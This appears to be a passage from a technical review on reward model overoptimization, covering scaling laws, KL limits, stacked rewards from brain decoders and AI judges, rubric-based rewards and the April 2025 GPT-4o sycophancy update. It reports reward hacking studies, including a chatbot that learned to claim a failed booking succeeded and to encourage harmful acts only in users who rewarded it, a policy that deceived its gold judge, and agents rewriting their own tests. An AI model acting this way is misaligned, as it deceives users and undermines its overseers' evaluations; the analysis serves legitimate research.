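The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but has an odd feature that earns it the top score. Best-of-n sampling then selects a bad answer of this kind about 1% of the time with $n=10$ and 63% of the time with $n=1{,}000$. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the optimizer doesn't need any representation of the evaluator's weakness to exploit it, because keeping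 the high-scoring answers is enough.

Reinforcement learning compounds the effect, since each rewarded answer makes similar answers more likely. According to *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), training can reinforce a flaw only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. The strength of the reinforcement also depends on how hard the question is. In GRPO, if one answer in a group of eight earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, its advantage is 2.6. If seven of the eight earn 1, each of those seven has an advantage of only 0.4. A trick that works on a question the policy can't otherwise answer is therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly as one that works on a question the policy usually gets right.

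### Gold reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the founding experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring overoptimization with human raters would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They judged the results by this model's score, the gold reward. The model also labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized policies against each smaller model's score, the proxy reward, and tracked both rewards.

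The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. This regime, in which the two move in opposite directions, is overoptimization. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$ as the distance from the starting policy, two formulas fit the change in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. This $\beta$ is not the weight on the KL penalty. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The table uses invented coefficients, with $\alpha=1$ for both methods, $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-n, and $\beta=0.5$ for reinforcement learning.

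| $d$ | KL divergence | $n$ needed for best-of-n | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 148 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.23 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=2$ and loses all its gain by $d=4$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at about $d=2.7$ and declines slowly. The columns aren't directly comparable, because reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward.

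Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it remained accurate up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold reward peaked higher and at a larger divergence. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

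Random noise alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy reward is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normal with mean zero, an output with proxy score $\hat x$ has an expected gold reward of

$$\hat x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

When the gold reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy reward, so it falls short of the proxy but never declines. It declines only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy changes. For instance, if longer answers were always better among the labeled examples, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

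The pattern doesn't depend on having a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. Under some conditions, however, gold reward provably keeps rising, as the theory below shows, so Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) overstate the case when they call its eventual decline "a structural guarantee" in their survey of the later work, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training and argues that some are harmless or even helpful.

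### How much optimization the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found that more labels raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but they had no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain over the starting policy from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ cannot exceed

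$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of gold reward among answers, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and a policy with no information about any other answer can at best pick the best relevant one among those. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average.

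Because of the logarithm, extra labels raise the ceiling slowly. With $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.01$, the ceiling is 2.5 for 1,000 comparisons and 4.5 for a million, so a thousand times as many labels raise it by about 80%. The useful KL budget also grows slowly, from about 3 to about 10. A policy that moves beyond this budget isn't using information from the labels and risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they took the highest gold reward over a range of $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root.

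The experiments also included noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking. The fit for the smallest proxy remained good, at 95%. But the noise was random and most likely on pairs with similar scores, and the theory does not cover a labeler that makes the same mistake every time. The experiments also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training a new one.

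### Low test error is not enough

In the example of the odd feature, the reward model misjudges one answer in 1,000. A test on random pairs would show at least 99.8% accuracy, yet best-of-1,000 returns a bad answer most of the time. If $e(a)$ is the size of the reward model's error on output $a$, then in general

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\ \le\ \max_a\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e].$$

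Best-of-$n$ can make an output at most $n$ times as likely as before. If the average error on the starting policy's outputs is 0.01, the average error after best-of-1,000 could therefore be as high as 10, a bound too loose to be useful. This is the worst case, but optimization pushes toward it whenever the errors are overestimates.

Label noise can make test results misleading. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared reward models trained with and without labeling errors against the true reward. The model trained with errors was closer to the true reward on the data used for reward learning, but further from it in the situations the policy encountered during its own training.

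Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar reversal in a chain of models for creative writing. They used votes on Reddit stories to train a "gold" judge with 32 billion parameters, which agreed with 79% of held-out votes. The gold judge labeled story pairs for training smaller judges, which were then used to train the policies. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed test pairs than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Among successive versions of one reasoning judge, the version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the comparison between them doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the worse results.

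### When a KL limit fails

Developers often limit the KL divergence between a policy and its starting point, hoping that a policy that stays close can't go far wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether this works depends on how common extreme errors are. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$.

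Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy can leave almost everything unchanged but produce outputs with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases. This adds at least 10 to its average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead produces an output with an error above a million once in 100,000 outputs, it still gains at least 10, with a divergence of 0.0003. The reward can grow without limit while the divergence goes to zero and the outputs get no better. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, adding 10 to the average reward through errors would require a divergence of 50.

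Their other main result is that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises the policy's true quality without limit. But independence is a demanding condition, and the result can fail without it. Suppose quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the proxy is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from average but has large random errors for outputs closer to average. Nearly all of the very highest scores then go to outputs of ordinary quality with large positive errors, so stricter selection eventually stops yielding better outputs. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall.

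They also checked two open reward models for heavy tails, and the scores mostly appeared light-tailed. A direct search for high-scoring text found nothing that a policy could exploit at low divergence. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13 and raised average reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out extreme errors elsewhere.

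A bounded reward rules out this failure. Rewards of ±1 or $1-p$ from a decoder are bounded, but log-odds and Bradley–Terry scores are not. A bound limits the reward for one output, but it does not prevent moderate errors that the policy can repeat at every step.

### Three routes through a stack

In a stack, the reward model's score for an action combines errors from different sources. Let $V$ be the person's true judgment of the action, $D$ the average label the decoder would give it over unlimited recordings, and $R$ the reward model's score, all on the same scale. Then

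$$R = V + (D-V) + (R-D).$$

The last term, $R-D$, is the reward model's own error. The reward model extrapolates badly to kinds of action with few labels. More labels reduce this error, especially labels for the policy's current actions. Gao and colleagues estimate that replacing the reward model with a freshly trained one in each of $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold reward. In the table above, four rounds would raise the reinforcement learning gain at $d=4$ from 1.23 to 4.0. This assumes the coefficients stay the same from round to round, but the survey by Wang and colleagues cites work in which the benefit of further rounds diminished.

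The middle term, $D-V$, contains the decoder's consistent errors, such as missing smooth mistakes more often than abrupt ones. More labels from the same decoder bring $R$ closer to $D$, so the reward model reproduces these errors more closely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes the same sequence in language models, where the reward model memorizes mistaken patterns in the labels and policy optimization then amplifies them.

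Suppose that, across a robot's possible movements, the true judgments have a variance of 1, the decoder's consistent errors 0.5 and the reward model's own errors 0.5, all normal and independent. Half of any gain in score is then real. Unlimited labels would remove the reward model's own errors and raise the real share to two-thirds. The remaining third would still be decoder error, which held-out decoded labels would not reveal because they contain the same errors. The rule that a larger dataset supports a larger KL budget therefore applies only to the reward model's own errors, $R-D$. Following it in a stack could lead the policy to exploit the decoder's errors more.

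Gao and colleagues' experiment cannot capture the gap between the labels and what people actually want, because its gold model is correct by definition. They list this gap as a second source of overoptimization.

With a live person, the policy can also change the signal. A wrong movement may be so slow or smooth that the watcher has no measurable reaction to it, and a better decoder wouldn't help because there is no response to decode. Dull behavior could also gradually make the watcher stop paying attention. In the earlier example of a watcher losing interest, a policy that made errors in 30% of its actions earned an average reward of 0.65 while the watcher was attentive, but a policy that makes errors in 40% of its actions would earn 0.72 once the watcher was bored.

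Whether training would find the gradual version depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, because the benefit of boring someone arrives later. A reward five steps ahead counts for 1% of its value with $\gamma=0.4$, as in the robot-arm experiment by Iturrate and colleagues, and for 95% with $\gamma=0.99$. At the higher setting, training could credit dull actions with the undeserved rewards that follow.

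The survey classifies tampering with the channel through which an evaluator observes the policy as the most advanced kind of reward hacking, such as when a coding agent rewrites its own tests. A robot that bores its watcher has a similar effect on its evaluation, but it could learn to do this through ordinary trial and error, without any advanced capability. Once recording ends and the reward model is fixed, the policy can no longer influence the person, but the labels they gave while inattentive remain in the training data. Collecting new labels helps with the reward model's own errors but gives the policy another chance to affect the signal.

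### Experiments that vary one link

No published experiment appears to measure how overoptimization changes with the number of learned models between a person and a policy. Some experiments do vary the quality of one model or of its labels.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) comes closest to varying the first stage. It used language models as simulated annotators, trained reward models on their preferences, and then optimized policies against those reward models. With 13 different annotators and some preferences flipped at random, the policies first improved and then got worse, as they did with real human labels. This decline also seemed to occur with random flips alone, though less strongly. With a single consistent GPT-4 annotator, the policies did not get worse. Human judges preferred the policy trained on the noisy simulated labels to an older OpenAI model in 43% of comparisons, slightly less than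 the 44% before that training. They preferred the policy trained on the consistent annotator's labels in 50%. Random label errors may therefore be enough to cause overoptimization when the dataset is limited.

Tests of the reward model alone would have given little warning of the harm from label noise. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models' test scores were fairly robust to flipped labels. The harm also depends on the task. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), mistakes in 5% to 10% of labels had little effect in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

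Raychev and colleagues varied the last judge in their chain. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter direct judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the policy's peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719 on an Elo scale, which ranks policies by their wins against each other. But the gold judge stayed the same and also did the rating, so if the policies exploited its errors, that would have counted as improvement. There are hints that this happened. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy began with the same line. A different model compared the best policies from the two kinds of judge and preferred the direct judge's in 42 of 80 cases, close to even.

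*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that errors can pass down a chain. A large gold judge labeled answers to train smaller judges, which were then used to train the policies. When the smaller judges gave a score directly, the training reward rose while the gold judge's scores fell, which is the usual pattern. When the smaller judges were trained to reason, the gold judge's scores rose too. The researchers read the answers and found that the policy had learned a systematic way of deceiving the gold judge, although it had never trained against that judge.

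The smaller judges may have learned the weakness from the gold judge, since the effect depended on training them on its written reasoning as well as its scores. But the same answers fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, so the weakness may be common to many language models. In either case, a plot of gold reward like the one in Gao and colleagues' experiment would have shown success and missed the weakness.

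### Why brain-signal studies could not have revealed it

Experiments with live decoded rewards have been too short and too simple for overoptimization to appear. Iturrate and colleagues' robot arm and the virtual-reality program that learned from decoded ratings each had at most four options at a time, and neither could discover unusual behavior that a decoder might overrate.

The amount of data is also small. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of all sizes were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. That threshold is for language models judging text, and Akinola and colleagues' tiny navigation network learned something useful from about 1,000 decoded labels. But sessions that short make it hard to distinguish a policy that exploited its reward model from one whose reward model was simply poor.

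In studies with longer training, the decoded signal usually lost its influence. Akinola and colleagues directly tested first-stage quality by varying the accuracy of simulated watchers, but they used a hand-written reward for the policy. Xu and colleagues reduced the weight on the decoded reward almost to zero, so the policy could hardly overoptimize it.

The simulated arms from Korea University trained on decoded rewards throughout, but the decoder read replayed recordings. If a rule chose a "wrong" or "right" recording to match each arm movement, every bad movement drew on the same pool of head-turn recordings. The decoder then missed slow drifts as often as sudden swings, so the arm had no pattern of decoder errors to exploit. If the recordings played in their original order, the decoded reward was unrelated to the arm's behavior. In both cases, the arm's movements could not bore or distract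 the people whose reactions were decoded, because those reactions were recorded before training began.

Detecting overoptimization also requires measuring the policy against both the learned reward and an independent standard at several points in training. The simulated-arm studies counted successes and collisions but had no measure of what else people wanted. One of them found worse results at the highest weight on the neural reward, but its results varied too much between runs to attribute this to overoptimization. A proper test would need people to rate the policy's behavior explicitly, without the decoder, both early and late in training.

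## AI labelers and user-reaction predictors in language-model training

Companies that train chatbots also put learned models between people and the reward, and they optimize much harder than any brain-signal experiment has. Sometimes people write instructions and a language model uses them to judge outputs. In other cases, a model learns to predict how users will react to an answer, such as whether they will click a heart.

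### Written principles as the human signal

*Constitutional AI*, from the AI company Anthropic, is an early example of the first arrangement. Anthropic's researchers wanted to train a harmless chatbot without asking people which answers were harmful. The human input on harmfulness was 16 short principles and a few worked examples.

Training had two phases. In the first, a model that had already learned to be helpful answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. It then criticized each reply in light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrote the reply. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten replies. People had written 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts, and a language model had written the rest.

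In the second phase, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each prompt, and a labeler model compared them as described earlier, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers mixed the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and trained a single preference model on all of them to supply the reward. Judgments of harm therefore passed through both the labeler and the preference model, while judgments of helpfulness passed through only the preference model. When the labeler reasoned before choosing, the researchers used a model that had learned from human ratings of helpfulness, which lengthened the chain.

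Crowdworkers found the policy trained on AI labels less harmful than policies trained on human labels of harm, but the comparison favored the AI labels. The workers who produced the human labels had simply chosen the less harmful reply, which often rewarded a flat refusal. For the final test, the researchers told raters to prefer replies that explained their objections. To update the human labels to match, the researchers would have had to collect them again, whereas a developer with an AI labeler can edit a sentence in its instructions and relabel everything.

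Policies trained for too long became harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. The researchers rewrote the principles to discourage accusatory replies, which seemed to help, although they gave no measurements.

### Taking the reward model out

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared AI and human labels directly. They trained two versions of PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, to summarize Reddit posts. One version's reward model learned from human preferences between summaries, and the other's learned from the preferences of PaLM 2 L, a much larger model. The reward model trained on AI preferences agreed with held-out human preferences 74% of the time, compared with 79% for the one trained on human preferences. Human raters still preferred the two versions' summaries equally often.

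In a further test, they removed the reward model. The labeler, now the small PaLM 2 XS, rated each new summary from 1 to 10, and this rating, averaged over the labeler's probabilities and rescaled, became the reward. The alternative was a reward model trained on the same labeler's preferences between pairs of summaries. The table shows how often human raters preferred the first policy in each row. Raters tend to favor longer summaries, so the last column estimates the result for summaries of equal length.

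| Comparison | Preferred | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| With reward model, against the starting policy | 68% | 59% |
| Without reward model, against the starting policy | 74% | 65% |
| Without reward model, against with reward model | 60% | 56% |

Removing a layer seems to have helped, but the experiment also changed the labeler's task from comparing two summaries to rating one at a time. The small labeler was poor at comparisons. When the researchers swapped the order of a pair, it chose the same position both times for 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the large labeler. They averaged the two verdicts, which cancels the bias but leaves little information about those pairs. The small labeler agreed with human preferences 63% of the time. If it did no better than chance on the 56%, it agreed with them about 79% of the time on the rest. Rating one summary at a time avoids this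 position bias, so part of the gain may come from the easier task.

Lee and colleagues suggest another cause. The reward model had learned from summaries written by the starting policy and became outdated as the policy changed, whereas the labeler graded each new summary as it was written. Retraining the reward model on recent summaries would have tested this. The experiment also used the weakest of their three labelers, so it is unclear whether removing the reward model would help as much with a good labeler.

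### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

Lambert describes how developers extended AI feedback from preference labels to evaluation, and then to rewards based on rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own weighted list of criteria, and a language model judge grades answers against it. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the judge finds that an answer meets the first and last, the reward is 0.7. A language model often writes the rubric too, which adds another learned model at the start of the chain. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Policies scored 35.9 when the rubric writer had reference answers and 32.0 when it did not.

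This kind of reward can fail because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then checked the grades. On medical criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel 83% of the time and the strong judge 92%.

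Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. This share grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. The growth may overstate the change in the policy's behavior. Once a policy has learned to meet the criteria it can, it has few genuine gains left, so wrong credits become a larger share of the new ones even if their number stays constant. But the policy did get worse. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a rise and fall like the one Gao and colleagues measured.

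The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the two made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the right one. A policy could therefore still learn to exploit the strong judge's mistakes.

An accurate judge doesn't make up for what the rubric omits. When the panel graded by the rubric, it preferred the answers of the policy given medical training with the strong judge to the original model's on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78%. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and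 only 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. The trained policy's answers were longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

No people rated these answers, and the researchers trained each combination of judge and subject only once. Still, language-model judges usually favor longer answers, so the panel's preference for the shorter originals is more convincing than the opposite result would have been.

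### Which biases a policy can exploit

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) lists three well-documented biases in language-model judges: they favor longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers from their own model family. A policy can exploit a bias only if it controls the feature that the judge favors.

The choice of judge can affect how long a policy's answers become during training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same medical rubrics with different judges, then counted the answers that reached a limit of 4,000 characters. The share rose from 4% before training to 16% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 43% with GPT-4o-mini, 76% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 97% with GPT-OSS-120B. Because the rubrics were identical, the differences must come mainly from the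 judges.

GPT-OSS-120B was also the accurate judge in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, so accuracy on individual criteria doesn't rule out a strong bias toward long answers. The comparison is loose because the judges in the length experiment gave each answer one overall rating. When the researchers added a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini, the share of answers at the length limit fell from 43% to 0.2%, and the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. The test cut answers off at about the same limit, which put long answers at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, so the score might not reflect any weakness of that judge that the policy had learned to exploit.

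Position bias makes an AI labeler's labels less informative, as it did with Lee and colleagues' small labeler. A policy can't use this bias to gain reward, because it doesn't choose whether its answer appears first or second.

It is less clear how much a policy inherits from a judge's preference for its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one small Gemma model overrated its own HealthBench answers by nearly 11 points, whereas Llama models showed no strong self-preference. The study tested grading but did not train a policy on the grades. In GRPO, a bonus that the judge adds equally to all the policy's answers cancels out, but training could still favor the answers in a group that are most like the judge's own.

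Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a bias in the reward to measure how quickly a policy would learn to exploit it. They added 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a specific format. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare in the policy's answers for training to reinforce it.

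The policy tended to find the bias sooner when good answers already had the feature. In the earliest case, the odds that an answer had the feature were about the same for good and bad answers. In the two latest cases, the odds for good answers were just over half those for bad ones. This pattern is tentative because there were only six cases, but it would help explain why length is such a common problem, since thorough answers tend to be long.

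The planted biases did varying amounts of damage. On an instruction-following test, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, below both the original model (31.7) and the policy trained without a planted bias (33.3). On HealthBench, the policy trained with a bonus for particular words scored 44.4, above the original model (42.8) but below the policy trained without the bonus (47.4).

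### Predicting which messages get a heart

The second arrangement uses a model trained on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can attach to a message from Meta's chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a million messages, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict from the conversation whether a message had received a heart.

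Strictly speaking, a user-reaction predictor is an ordinary reward model with an unusual label, not a stack, because a click needs no decoding and only one learned model comes between the user and the policy. But like a brain decoder, it is trained on records of events that are not quite judgments. An error-related potential can reflect surprise, and users often click a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation.

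Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the real rate of hearts. However, the predictor was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals.

Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter model with three rewards: the predicted chance of a heart, and the scores of two reward models trained on expert ratings of helpfulness and safety. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed, varied the weight on hearts, and tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

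| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in real hearts | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, even to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

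But farewells can't explain much of the increase in hearts. At the highest weight, about 2 more messages in every 100 contained "bye". If each was twice as likely as average to get a heart, the total would rise by about 2%, not 28%. Most of the gain probably came from the more cheerful tone that the researchers also noticed. The gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

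Real users did leave more hearts, so the policy was not mainly exploiting errors in the predictor. Hearts are weak evidence of whether an answer is helpful or true, so a more accurate predictor of hearts would have had the same problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

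OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made its model more sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

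This is only moderate evidence against thumbs data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no version of the update trained without the thumbs signal. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it turned thumbs into a reward. During training, the reward signals score newly written answers that no user has seen. A model that predicts thumbs would be the obvious way to score them, but OpenAI doesn't mention one.

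The account is clearer about why OpenAI's checks failed. Offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company's live trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A policy trained to earn thumbs-up ratings would tend to do well on this measure whether or not its responses deserved them.

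### Users who reward harmful answers

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to play the users of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot and rate its replies. They trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, without a separate reward model, and repeated the process for several rounds.

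In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The users really were satisfied, so a decoder that measured their satisfaction perfectly would have given the same reward.

In another scenario, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as use drugs. Only 2% of them gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it. The chatbot learned to identify those users from how the prompts described them, and it encouraged them while answering the rest appropriately. After this training, its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

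Safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. With this filtering, the chatbot in the booking scenario stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful replies. The experiments therefore show what training on exploitable feedback can do, but they don't measure how much of that feedback real people give. They also show that a policy can learn to give harmful replies even if few users reward them, as long as it can recognize those users.

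### How far the comparison with brain decoders goes

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe AI feedback as a compressed version of one model's approximation of human values, so the policy inherits the labeler's blind spots. A reward model trained on decoded brain signals similarly inherits the decoder's consistent errors, and more labels from the same source don't help in either case.

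An AI labeler, however, can produce almost unlimited labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that labeling a pair of summaries cost about $0.06 at 2023 prices, including a second query with the order reversed. Developers can therefore use an AI labeler to grade the policy's newest outputs throughout training, which is impractical with a person watching a robot.

The drawback of an AI judge is that it tends to repeat its mistakes, which makes them easier for the policy to learn, as Egashira and colleagues found with faulty verifiers. The noise in a brain decoder's output makes it slow to learn from but may also make it harder to exploit.

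Researchers can also examine an AI labeler in ways they can't examine a person's reaction. They can swap the order of two answers and ask again, or change one sentence and see whether the grade changes. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit into types, partly by using the judges' written explanations. An experimenter can rerun a brain decoder on a stored recording, but can't repeat a person's first reaction to a robot movement.

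Brain decoders and AI judges also differ in whose judgments they get wrong. A decoder's errors vary partly from person to person, so recruiting more people averages out some of the errors. An AI judge's bias toward long answers affects the labels for every user, so adding users doesn't reduce it. However, the judge doesn't give less weight to people whose brain signals are hard to read, as a decoder can. A model that predicts heart reactions brings back some of this unequal weighting, because its training data doesn't distinguish satisfied users who never leave hearts from dissatisfied ones.

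## Checking and repairing a stacked reward

When a policy trained on a stacked reward behaves badly, the cause may be the decoder, the reward model, or too much optimization against both. Each cause needs a different repair, and the wrong repair can do harm. For example, if the decoder is biased, training the reward model on more decoded labels makes it reproduce that bias more closely.

### Locating the fault

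To find the fault, a designer needs a small set of actions that people have judged explicitly and neither model was trained on. Suppose there are 100 such actions, and the reward model matches the decoder on 90 of them but matches the human judgments on only 60.

| Which model agrees with the person | Actions |
|---|---|
| Both | 56 |
| Neither | 34 |
| Only the decoder | 6 |
| Only the reward model | 4 |

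The decoder judges 62 actions correctly, so it is the main problem. Without the full table, the designer could still have worked out that the decoder judges between 50 and 70 correctly, because the two models disagree on only 10 actions and their scores can therefore differ by at most 10. Unlimited decoded labels would not help much. The reward model would match the decoder at least as often as it does now, so it would still misjudge at least 28 actions in 100.

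The 90% agreement is a bad sign. If the decoder's 38 mistakes were random, even a perfect reward model would agree with the decoder on only about 62 of the 100 actions. The reward model doesn't receive the brain recording, so to agree on 90 it must have learned to predict most of the mistakes from the situation and the action, which means the mistakes are consistent. A reward model that had averaged out random errors might agree with the person 95% of the time but with the decoder only 61% of the time, so a designer who tested only on held-out decoded labels would choose the worse model.

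One hundred judgments are enough to find a large fault, since the 95% interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, but they are too few to compare kinds of movement. If only 20 of the actions are smooth errors, the standard error for that group is about 11 percentage points. A designer who suspects a problem with smooth errors should therefore collect extra judgments of them and analyze those separately. The person should also answer after the recording window closes, because a button press can change the EEG. Someone who can answer only with slow eye movements could still judge a few dozen actions, far fewer than training requires.

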